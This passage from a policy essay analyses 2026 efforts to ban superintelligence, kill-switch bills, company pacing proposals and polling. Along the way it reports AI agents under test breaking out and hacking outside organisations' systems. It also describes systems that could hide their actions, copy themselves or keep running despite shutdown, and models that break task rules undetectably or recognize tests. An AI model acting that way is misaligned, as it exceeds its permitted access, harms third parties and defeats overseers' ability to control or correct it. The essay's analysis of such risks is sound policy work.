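Even with a precise definition, prosecutors would still have a timing problem. Before a company trains a system, only a plan exists, and the developers often don't know what the system will be able to do. Tests after training may reveal its abilities, though no experiment could safely determine whether it could destroy humanity. If the sponsors are right about the danger, it may also be too late by then to stop a superintelligent system.

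Tests may also become less reliable as models improve. According to Mondaq, research by the UK's AI Security Institute suggests that more capable models could break a task's rules in ways that are harder to detect. ControlAI proposes hiding tests from the company, but this would not prevent the model from recognizing them.

Both bills deal with this partly by punishing recklessness, so a prosecutor would not always have to prove that anyone meant to build superintelligence. ControlAI's bill goes further by having the court presume a substantial risk of developing superintelligence if a company's work had materially improved a listed skill. The prosecutor would still have to show that the company ignored the risk or took it when a reasonable person would not have. Ignoring the required precautions would usually be enough to prove this.

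A presumption like that makes convictions easier, but it burdens people who were working on something else. A researcher may not know that a new training method will improve a model's hacking until they try it. The draft gives individuals a defence if they could not reasonably have known and took all reasonable steps to avoid an offence. Cautious researchers might still avoid whole areas of work, or move abroad.

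Supporters of the bills accept that risk because they think waiting for proof would be worse. Sanders told reporters that he would rather people call him an alarmist than "a father or grandfather who is asleep at the wheel", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. When Sobel introduced his bill, he warned that "this is the least powerful or autonomous that AI systems will ever be". These are good reasons to act before the evidence is complete, but they don't help a jury decide which systems are illegal.

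### Permanent and conditional bans

The 2025 statement calls for a conditional ban on superintelligence, but the American ban is permanent and the British draft has no condition for lifting its ban.

Both bills define superintelligence by what it could do, so solving the alignment problem would not make it legal. A system that reliably obeyed its developers would still exceed human performance in most domains, and it could still help them overthrow a government. Some supporters may want even a controllable superintelligence banned, since it would give its owners enormous power. The statement's condition about science mainly concerns safety and control, so signing it does not commit anyone to that view.

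A permanent ban is easier to enforce than the statement's conditional one because judges would not have to decide whether scientists had reached a consensus or whether a poll showed enough public support. But legislators could write a conditional ban by naming an official to propose lifting it and requiring a vote to confirm the decision. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill has a similar procedure for changing its definition of advanced AI, in which the energy secretary would propose a rule and Congress would have to approve it.

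## What are governments adopting instead of a ban?

Governments adopted very little in 2026 that could stop a company from building superintelligence. California, New York and Illinois have laws on transparency and audits, and six American companies made voluntary promises at the White House in September. Congress had stronger bills before it, including two that would let officials suspend or shut down a dangerous model, but was not known to have passed any by early December. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have proposed limits on how fast or how far AI advances, though neither wants development to stop.

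### Emergency powers in Congress

By late July, Congress had passed only one AI law in its current term, against sharing deepfakes and "revenge porn", according to the law firm Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status*. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, had just postponed work on a wider package because senators could not agree on it.

The most developed bill in the House is the FRONTIER Act, listed as H.R. 9925 in Restrepo's *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and four others. It would require developers of frontier models, the most advanced AI, to undergo audits and assess risks, with duties that depend on a company's revenue and resources. A new under secretary of commerce would license the auditors, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated,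 what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use, but only after finding that the model "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to another law firm's survey, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Like Sanders and Casar's ban, this power would cover unreleased models. Companies could keep developing a model unless the government made that finding, whereas the 2025 statement would bar anyone from developing superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe.

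Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the narrower AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. It would require companies to keep the technical means to shut down their AI systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

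A kill switch is useful if a system misbehaves while its developer can still reach it. It might not work on the systems that ban supporters fear most, which could hide their actions or copy themselves to other computers. According to Crowell & Moring, Sanders and Casar's bill counts a system's ability to keep running when someone tries to shut it down as one sign of superintelligence. Lieu's bill would work only on systems without that ability, so it depends on developers having solved at least part of the alignment problem.

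Senators returned to the subject in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against harm. The draft would let the government block unsafe models, but it would also override state AI laws. Josh Hawley, who preferred lawsuits to a pause in 2023, now has a bill with Connecticut Democrat Chris Murphy that would make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking.

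### Khanna's conditional ban

Ro Khanna has co-sponsored Sanders and Casar's bill, according to Crowell & Moring, and plans one of his own. His Human Control Over AI Act would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards were in place. Employees of AI companies could face criminal penalties for deploying unauthorised systems or disabling safeguards. The bill would also treat deploying a model that destroys civilian populations as a crime against humanity. Khanna had not introduced it by mid-November.

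This is close to a conditional ban, which in that respect makes it more like the 2025 statement than Sanders and Casar's permanent ban is. But Khanna's condition would be easier to meet than the statement's. Congress could put every safeguard on his list in place without scientists agreeing that they would work, and without asking whether the public wanted self-improving AI. Khanna accepts that nobody can manage such systems today, but assumes that regulation could make them manageable.

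### The British shutdown amendments

Alex Sobel proposed a shutdown power in the spring, months before his proposed ban. His amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would let ministers switch off data centres or AI systems that posed a catastrophic risk to people's lives, essential services or national security. Data centre operators would have to install shutdown equipment and hold regular emergency exercises, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. After an incident, they would have to reduce the risk and set up monitoring before restarting.

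Ministers would have to give as much notice as possible, and an operator could challenge the decision in the High Court. These protections matter because a mistaken shutdown could cut off hospitals or banks that used the same data centre. The 11 MPs who supported the amendment included George Freeman, a former Conservative science minister, and Labour's John McDonnell. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a similar last-resort power in the Lords, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*.

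The government rejected the amendment, arguing that people could still develop or misuse a system abroad. That is a good objection for a system running in California, but a poor one for a system attacking British infrastructure from a British data centre, one of the cases the amendment was meant to cover. Andrea Miotti, whose group ControlAI supported the amendment, also wanted ministers to be able to act if they believed someone was developing superintelligence in Britain.

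### State laws and the White House accord

American states have gone further than Congress. California's Senate Bill 53 requires safety plans and incident reports, and protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also passed legislation, and together the three states' laws cover transparency and audits.

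These laws help outsiders notice that a company is taking risks, but they don't ban superintelligence. A company could comply with a disclosure requirement by publishing a mediocre plan and following it. Supporters hope that public criticism or an auditor's report would push such a company to do better.

At the federal level, Trump chose a voluntary agreement. On 29 September, a week after he promised the UN he would encourage superintelligence, he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, welcomed the accord but warned that one company breaking its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger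 the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

| Measure | Stage by early December 2026 | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House | Officials can recognise a catastrophic risk in time |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced in the House | People can still shut the system down when the order comes |
| Human Control Over AI Act | Planned; not introduced by mid-November | Federal safeguards can make self-improving AI safe |
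| UK shutdown amendments | Proposed in both Houses; refused by the government | The system runs on computers that ministers can reach |
| State laws | Enacted in California, New York and Illinois | Companies can manage the danger if outsiders are watching |
| White House accord | Signed, but voluntary | Companies can manage the danger and will keep their promises |

### The companies' proposals

In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for "pacing", in which companies slow the growth of AI's abilities so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, set out what a law might contain. He still thinks that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not get there first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that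 people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely.

Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, and Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, describe his five principles:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
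- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine every frontier model, and the government could block its release, training or internal use.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees.
- Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors.
- Companies could not train or deploy increasingly capable models without meeting matching safety standards.

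The waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement. If each new model helps build the next, progress could accelerate until people can no longer follow it. Even if training took no time, a 90-day wait would allow at most about four rounds a year, and a 60-day wait about six. But neither wait would limit how much each model improved on the last, and older models could presumably keep doing research in the meantime.

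Anthropic has begun to apply some of the principles to itself. Since mid-October it has given six METR researchers nearly the same access as an employee, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. It also delayed the main training of its next model from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic's waiting period is only 14 days, which would allow up to 26 rounds a year. Technology commentator Michael Parekh notes that the company calls its measures experiments, not permanent commitments.

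Hours after Amodei's proposal, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, ask for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety techniques improved and people's abilities grew. Companies would also have to show adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would focus on whether a company can reliably monitor what its model does.

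Altman and Brockman argue that alignment alone would not be enough, because people could lose control even of a perfectly aligned system if it was far beyond their understanding, according to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*. Ban supporters could make the same argument. Altman and Brockman also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control by building it. Unlike the 2025 statement, their proposal would let companies keep building more capable systems as long as they passed each threshold.

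OpenAI suggests measuring capability mainly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. If that probability is always one in ten, the model's perplexity is 10, as though it were guessing among ten equally likely tokens. If the probability rises to one in five, the perplexity falls to 5, so a lower number means a better model.

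Regulators could calculate perplexity much more easily than they could judge whether a system outperforms people in most domains. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and do not reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A limit based on perplexity would therefore not capture some of the same progress that a compute threshold misses. OpenAI also does not specify who would enforce the limits or what governments would do.

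### Pacing or prohibition?

Pacing has some political advantages over a ban. The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act both have Republican and Democratic sponsors, and they would give new powers to existing departments instead of creating a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Under pacing, patients could still benefit from new medical AI. To answer the objection about China, Amodei wants to combine American regulation with stricter chip export controls and better protection against theft. He hopes this would preserve the American lead while companies slowed down.

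These proposals are more feasible than a ban but may still fail. WLRN reported that Trump dismissed the September calls for a slowdown and called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the administration would veto anything Congress passed. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan was more hopeful because she thought Republicans had seen the consequences of doing nothing. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) found little enthusiasm for Amodei's proposals outside his own company.

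Some supporters of stricter regulation doubt that Anthropic means what Amodei writes. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who liked much of Amodei's essay but objected that Anthropic had supported only one federal bill. That bill, an industry draft from October, would override some state laws and let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent catastrophic danger. The FRONTIER Act has almost the same test for its emergency power. Amodei asks for a lower threshold, "an unacceptable risk to the public". Anthropic could answer Bullock by lobbying for a bill with that wording.

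Ban supporters object to pacing even if the companies are sincere. Sanders compared AI development to racing towards a cliff, where the driver has to brake rather than just ease off the accelerator. Miotti argued that slowing down "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat". Common Dreams reported that Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, thought Amodei's waiting periods were too short and that the industry could still get dangerously close to full self-improvement.

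Miotti goes too far. If researchers can learn to control superintelligence, more time makes them more likely to do so before anyone builds it. If they can't, slowing down only postpones the disaster. Sanders's cliff comparison assumes disaster is certain, whereas Amodei thinks careful developers can make the risk very small. So the disagreement is partly about whether researchers can solve the alignment problem in the time gained by slowing down.

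Amodei's fifth principle could turn pacing into something like the conditional ban in the 2025 statement. If a company had to prove that it could control a stronger model before training it, and nobody knew how, regulators would have to refuse every application. The effect would depend largely on what regulators accepted as proof. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI's development, argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become. They fear that companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval", according to Common Dreams.

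This is the best argument against judging models one at a time, but the ban bills have the same problem. When the evidence is unclear, Sanders and Casar would err on the side of outlawing some harmless systems. A regulator who had to approve or reject each model would instead face pressure from the company to approve it, and might do so because the tests had found nothing wrong.

### Did the ban make milder measures easier to pass?

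A radical demand can help moderate campaigners by making their proposals look reasonable, which sociologists call a positive radical flank effect. Calls for a ban might have had this effect on AI regulation. A company that fears a permanent ban has more reason to accept audits, and a Republican who would never vote with Sanders could support the FRONTIER Act as the sensible alternative.

Most of these alternatives were proposed before the bans, so the bans cannot simply explain them. Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in June or July (accounts differ) and Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July, while Sanders and Casar announced their ban only in September. Sobel also proposed his shutdown power before his ban. The 2025 statement came before all of these bills and may have made lawmakers more receptive to them. But Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, who announced another bipartisan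 bill on AI agents six days after Sanders and Casar announced their ban, cited the hacking of Hugging Face, according to WLRN.

The FRONTIER Act has gained support since then, going from five co-sponsors when Obernolte introduced it to 11 by mid-November. The proposed ban may have helped by making the Act look moderate, but Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and the November election could also explain the increase. Congress hasn't passed the Act yet.

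The call for a ban could also have made milder measures harder to pass. When the companies called for pacing, Trump suggested that strong regulation would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy", as if they had asked for a ban. In Britain, ministers rejected Sobel's proposed ban and later refused the shutdown power too. If the proposed ban made that power look moderate, that didn't change the government's mind.

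To show that the proposed ban helped, a researcher would first need a milder bill that passed. The researcher could then check whether the deciding votes came from members who had opposed similar measures before the ban was proposed, and whether those members cited the ban as a reason in letters, private notes or interviews. Lobbying records could show whether companies dropped their opposition to audits once a ban became a serious possibility. Comparing state legislatures with and without ban bills might also help, if they were equally worried about AI beforehand. Researchers could test part of the argument sooner by asking legislators' staff to judge the FRONTIER Act after telling half of them, chosen at random, about the proposed ban.

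## Why did the call for a ban get further than the call for a pause?

The call for a ban got further mainly because, in the summer of 2026, AI agents that laboratories were testing broke into other organisations' computers. The Future of Life Institute had published its statement nine months earlier, and no ban bill appears to have reached Congress or Parliament in that time. Sponsors for a ban bill came forward in both countries within about seven weeks of the first laboratory disclosing a break-in. The statement's wording, public opinion and the alliance behind the ban each explain less, although campaigners probably helped turn alarm into legislation by having a proposal ready.

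| Time since publication | Letter of March 2023 (pause) | Statement of October 2025 (ban) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Hearing or formal reply: two US Senate hearings and written answers from British ministers | Hearing or formal reply: British ministers answered peers who asked for a prohibition or a moratorium |
| 12 months | No change | Bill introduced, in both the US Congress and the UK Parliament |
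| 24 months | No change | Not due until October 2027 |

The ban leads by only one grade. A single member can introduce a bill, so the lead depends on decisions by Sanders, Casar and Sobel. The pause also got its first legislative text sooner. Essayli introduced his California resolution five weeks after the letter became public, but nobody announced a ban bill until more than ten months after the statement came out. The table leaves out the resolution because it would have had no legal force.

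### Was the ban a better remedy?

The ban has a narrower target than the pause, which should have made it easier to support. The British bill fits this explanation, since it would not pause other advanced AI, but the American bill combines the ban with a pause even stricter than the one the 2023 letter requested. If the pause had failed in 2023 because it was too broad, Sanders and Casar would have had good reason to leave it out of their bill. Their decision to include it suggests that something other than the wording had changed.

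The statement's exit condition explains even less. It may have helped the Institute collect signatures, but neither bill kept it.

It probably mattered that only governments can impose a prohibition. In 2023 the Foreign Office could answer a question about the pause by saying that the letter was not aimed at any government. Ministers could not give that answer about the ban in 2026, but they still rejected it within a day on other grounds. Essayli had also shown that a willing legislator could easily redirect the pause letter's demand to Washington.

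The statement's lack of a deadline fits the timing better. The letter asked for an immediate pause of at least six months, and by September 2023 the Institute itself was calling it expired. A British law takes about a year to pass, so the demand was out of date before Parliament could have met it. If agents had broken into outside systems in 2024, campaigners would have had to write a new demand, whereas the statement's demand was still current when the incidents happened.

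Campaigners also had a draft bill for Britain, which nobody had for the pause in 2023. ControlAI published its text the day before Sobel addressed the Commons. This seems to fit Kingdon's view that advocates need a proposal ready before an issue gets attention, though it is not clear whether ControlAI began drafting before the July incident. If it began afterwards, it wrote the bill quickly and did not have it ready in advance. In Washington, the sponsors were still rewording their definition of superintelligence after they announced their bill, so they probably did not have a finished text ready.

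The statement's wording has not changed since 22 October 2025, so if the wording alone had been enough to persuade legislators, a bill should have appeared that winter. The call for a ban made some progress in Britain before the incidents. Peers debated a moratorium in January, and by mid-June Des Browne, a former defence secretary, had called for a prohibition in a commentary for the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank. Browne (2026) argued that no state has an interest in anyone developing a technology that nobody can control. Both were signs of growing support among people who follow security policy, but neither led to a bill.

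### The incidents and the resignation

Three companies lost control of systems they were testing. In late July, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and it later acknowledged that its models had also got into four other services. Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models reached the internet during outside evaluations and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta admitted that one of its models had hacked another company after a mistake in setting up a test. MeriTalk (2026) reported that Sanders's office cited such incidents at all three companies as the reason for the bill.

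These incidents fit the argument for a ban unusually well. The senators had hardly discussed loss of control in 2023, but by August 2026 legislators could point to named victims. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) linked both bills to growing fears that powerful systems would escape human control.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| January | Peers debate a moratorium in the House of Lords |
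| March | Sanders announces a bill to halt the building of data centres |
| Late July | OpenAI discloses that its models broke into outside systems |
| 3 September | Sanders and Casar announce their ban |
| 8 September | Sobel introduces his ban; Coxon announces his resignation from Anthropic |
| 23–24 September | Sanders and Casar introduce their bill |
| 3 November | Democrats win both chambers of Congress |

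Jacob Coxon resigned too late to have prompted either bill. He accused AI developers of "gambling with our lives" five days after Sanders and Casar announced their bill, on the day Sobel spoke. But his warning gave the sponsors new material. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. His colleague Samuel Marks said developers carried on partly for commercial reasons and because they feared less responsible rivals. According to Common Dreams, Casar called it an emergency and asked Congress to hold hearings and pass the ban.

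Dramatic events had led to the introduction of a ban bill, but congressional leaders responded with less urgency, and the bill did not get a hearing. Paul Williams of the Center for Public Enterprise, a think tank, complained that the Senate committee that oversees technology had no AI hearings scheduled for the next four months and was prioritizing a bill on college sports.

The dates alone don't prove that the incidents caused the bills. Both legislatures take a summer break, so September was the natural time to introduce new bills. Sanders had also been moving toward a ban for months, so he might eventually have proposed one even without the events of July. The incidents probably made him act sooner and persuaded him to go further.

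Other members of Congress cited the same hacking when they proposed standards for AI agents, so the incidents can explain why legislators acted that summer, but not why a few of them chose a ban.

Alarm alone probably does not explain the ban bills, because it should have produced them in more countries. News of the incidents reached governments everywhere, but the leaders of 20 countries who responded together in September did not ask for a ban. The only known ban bills are from the United States, where a senator was already looking for ways to slow the industry, and Britain, where a campaign group had been working towards one for months. A bill in a smaller country may have escaped notice.

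### Was the public more in favour of a ban?

Pollsters have asked Americans about both a pause and a ban, often on behalf of organisations with a position on AI. YouGov (2023) asked about a pause less than a week after the letter's release. Rethink Priorities, a research group, repeated the question later that month with more neutral wording. The 2025 figures on superintelligence come from the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). The institute sponsored the poll and also issued the call for a ban.

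The sponsors of the 2026 polls had interests too. The AI Policy Institute, which published *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), advocates caution about AI. Data for Progress, which asked about the American bill, is a progressive polling firm. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports its results. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports the results of a poll that the research firm Public First conducted for Politico.

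| Date | Pollster or sponsor | US sample | What the question proposed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | YouGov | 20,810 adults | A six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, after a description of the letter | 69% for |
| April 2023 | Rethink Priorities | 2,444 adults | A pause on some AI research, after views from both sides | 51% for, 25% against |
| September–October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | 2,000 adults | No superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or ever | 64% for |
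| September–October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | The same adults | An immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe | 64% for |
| June 2026 | AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters | No smarter-than-human AI until companies can demonstrate control | 82% agreed, 8% disagreed |
| June 2026 | AI Policy Institute | The same voters | A choice between mandatory safety standards and a ban on systems more powerful than today's | 66% standards, 21% ban |
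| September 2026 | Data for Progress | More than 1,300 likely voters | The Sanders and Casar bill | 68% for, 25% against |
| September 2026 | Public First | 2,064 adults | A choice between pausing and continuing the development of more advanced models | 48% pause, 31% continue |

The pause was already popular in 2023, but Congress didn't produce a bill that spring. When Rethink Priorities asked people about the pause, twice as many supported it as opposed it, even after being told that some technology leaders disagreed with the letter. The Institute's own poll also doesn't show that people preferred the ban, since the same share backed an immediate pause.

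Only some of the 64% who opposed superhuman AI in that poll wanted what the statement proposes. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* splits them into 30% who thought nobody should ever develop it and 34% who would allow it once someone had confirmed it was safe and controllable. (The Institute is a donor to Transformer's publisher.) Support for a permanent ban, which Sanders later proposed, was therefore about as high as support for a conditional one.

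Many Americans also disliked the idea of superintelligence well before the statement. In an earlier survey, 63% said regulation should aim to prevent it and only 16% disagreed (PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI*). In Britain, a YouGov poll of 2,344 adults found 60% in favour of banning "smarter-than-human" models (Slashdot's *Most Britons Back Ban on 'Smarter-than-Human' AI Models, Poll Shows*). Another poll, by YouGov and ControlAI, found 73% in favour of halting the rapid development of superintelligence (ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025)). Sobel's bill came at least eight months after both YouGov polls.

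Support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative. When the AI Policy Institute asked people to choose between a ban and no regulation, the ban won by 63% to 17%. When the alternative was mandatory safety standards, two-thirds chose the standards. The ban in these questions would have covered anything more powerful than today's AI until research proved it safe, so it was closer to the 2023 pause than to the 2025 statement.

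On a question much closer to the statement, 82% opposed building smarter-than-human AI before companies could control it, which is some evidence that a narrower target is more popular. But that question only asked people to agree or disagree, and survey respondents tend to agree with statements that sound reasonable. The same caution applies to the 68% who supported Sanders and Casar's bill, some of whom would probably have preferred safety standards if the pollster had offered them.

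The polls don't show that the incidents increased public support for a pause. Public First asked its question just after the resignation, when the news was at its worst for the industry, and found less support than either poll had in April 2023. Its question presented the benefits of more powerful AI alongside the dangers, which may explain the lower figure. According to the Ukrainian site irtafax.com, results in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain were similar, with 45% to 51% supporting a pause across all six countries. A pollster would have to repeat an earlier question word for word to measure the effect of the incidents.

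Public attention to AI did grow. In 2023 fewer than 1% of Americans named it as the country's most important problem, according to AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), and Rethink Priorities estimated that 72% worried about it little or not at all in their daily lives. By October 2026, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten wanted the government to make keeping it under human control a high priority (AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Legislators have more reason to sponsor a bill on a subject voters are talking about, even if voters' opinions have hardly changed.

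### The exit poll

The most widely quoted sign of this attention is an NBC exit poll in November, which found that 56% of voters considered AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to the Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. Lau and colleagues wrote that voters seemed to have given lawmakers a mandate to address AI. But the sponsors had introduced their bills two months before the poll, so they could not have been responding to it and at most anticipated the public mood.

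The question also combined AI with data centres. When researchers asked 1,000 American adults in August to explain their views on data centres in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills, while 13% expressed distrust of AI or the industry, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). But CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that voters who expected AI to do more harm than good were also the ones who opposed data centres nearby.

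Even people who worry about AI itself mostly worry about dangers other than human extinction. In an October poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems and 65% a high risk to jobs, but only 33% a high risk of extinction (The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). A member of Congress could satisfy many of these voters with security rules and help for people who lose their jobs.

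### Support from left and right

Unlike the 2023 letter, the 2025 statement had prominent political signatories from both the left and the right. The alliance was still active in September 2026, when Sanders and Bannon headlined a Washington forum called the Pro-Human Assembly, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*.

This breadth did little to get the American bill introduced. People on the left and right had signed the statement by the day it came out, but nine months passed without a bill. The bill's sponsors were from the left, and no Republican in Congress is known to have joined them, even though Data for Progress found that 63% of Republican voters supported the proposal. Republicans in Congress may be following Trump, or they may doubt that this support would survive a campaign against the bill. Trump's voters were almost evenly divided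 in the Public First poll, with 44% for a pause and 40% for continuing. The only known legislative text for the 2023 pause came from a Republican, so the pause had some appeal on the right even without a famous alliance behind it.

Organisation made more difference in Britain. ControlAI had helped peers and MPs for months, and the January debates came well before any laboratory disclosed an incident. The campaign therefore deserves some credit for the formal replies and the draft bill. The cross-party letter to Burnham shows how quickly the campaign could gather support, but it does not explain why the bill appeared, because Sobel had already introduced it.

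The ban's opponents had money too. Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026) reports that political groups with ties to OpenAI and Anthropic had spent more than $55 million on the 2026 elections by the time of a survey in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. Roughly three-quarters of the voters surveyed said they were less likely to support a candidate who took such money. The spending probably discouraged some members of Congress from supporting strict limits on AI, but it also gave Casar an argument, and he asked fellow Democrats to refuse the money.

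Party politics may explain part of the American result better than the alliance does. In 2023 a Democratic president was preparing his own measures on AI, so worried Democrats could wait for him. In 2026 Sanders and Casar faced a president who rejected regulation, and an election was two months away. Their bill could not pass, but it gave them something to campaign on. This does not explain Sobel's actions, because Sobel's party was in government and was not facing a general election.

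The election may also have strengthened support for both a pause and a ban. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed supports a pause, and Crowell & Moring describe his framework as also including a ban on superintelligence. William Lawrence, who won a House seat in Michigan, campaigned for a pause in AI development. The call for a pause has therefore gained support alongside the newer call for a ban, which again suggests that circumstances mattered more than the choice between the two.

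### Two cases with one author

Comparing the two documents cannot separate all these explanations, because too much changed between 2023 and 2025. AI systems became far more capable, the incidents occurred, the presidency changed hands and campaigners gained experience. Any of these could have helped the call for a ban, and some may have helped only in combination.

The cases are not independent either. The Future of Life Institute wrote both texts, many of the same scientists signed them, and the Institute could use what it learned from the first campaign to plan the second. The letter may also have contributed directly to the American bill. Sanders cited it in June 2026 as a warning that Congress had ignored. He and Casar did not mention the statement when they announced and introduced their ban. Some of the statement's apparent success could therefore be a delayed effect of the letter.

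The British and American bills are also not two separate tests. Their sponsors were reacting to the same incident and went public within five days of each other, and ControlAI lobbied legislators in both countries.

Dated drafts would help show how much it mattered that a remedy was ready. If ControlAI commissioned its bill before July, the campaign was already waiting for an opportunity, which the incidents provided. If Sanders's staff began writing a ban in the spring, the incidents mattered less than they seem to. The coming year may provide another test. If laboratories report no further escapes and legislators lose interest, that would support the view that the incidents drove the ban's progress. If the ban keeps gaining sponsors without new escapes, its design and its campaigners probably deserve more of the credit.
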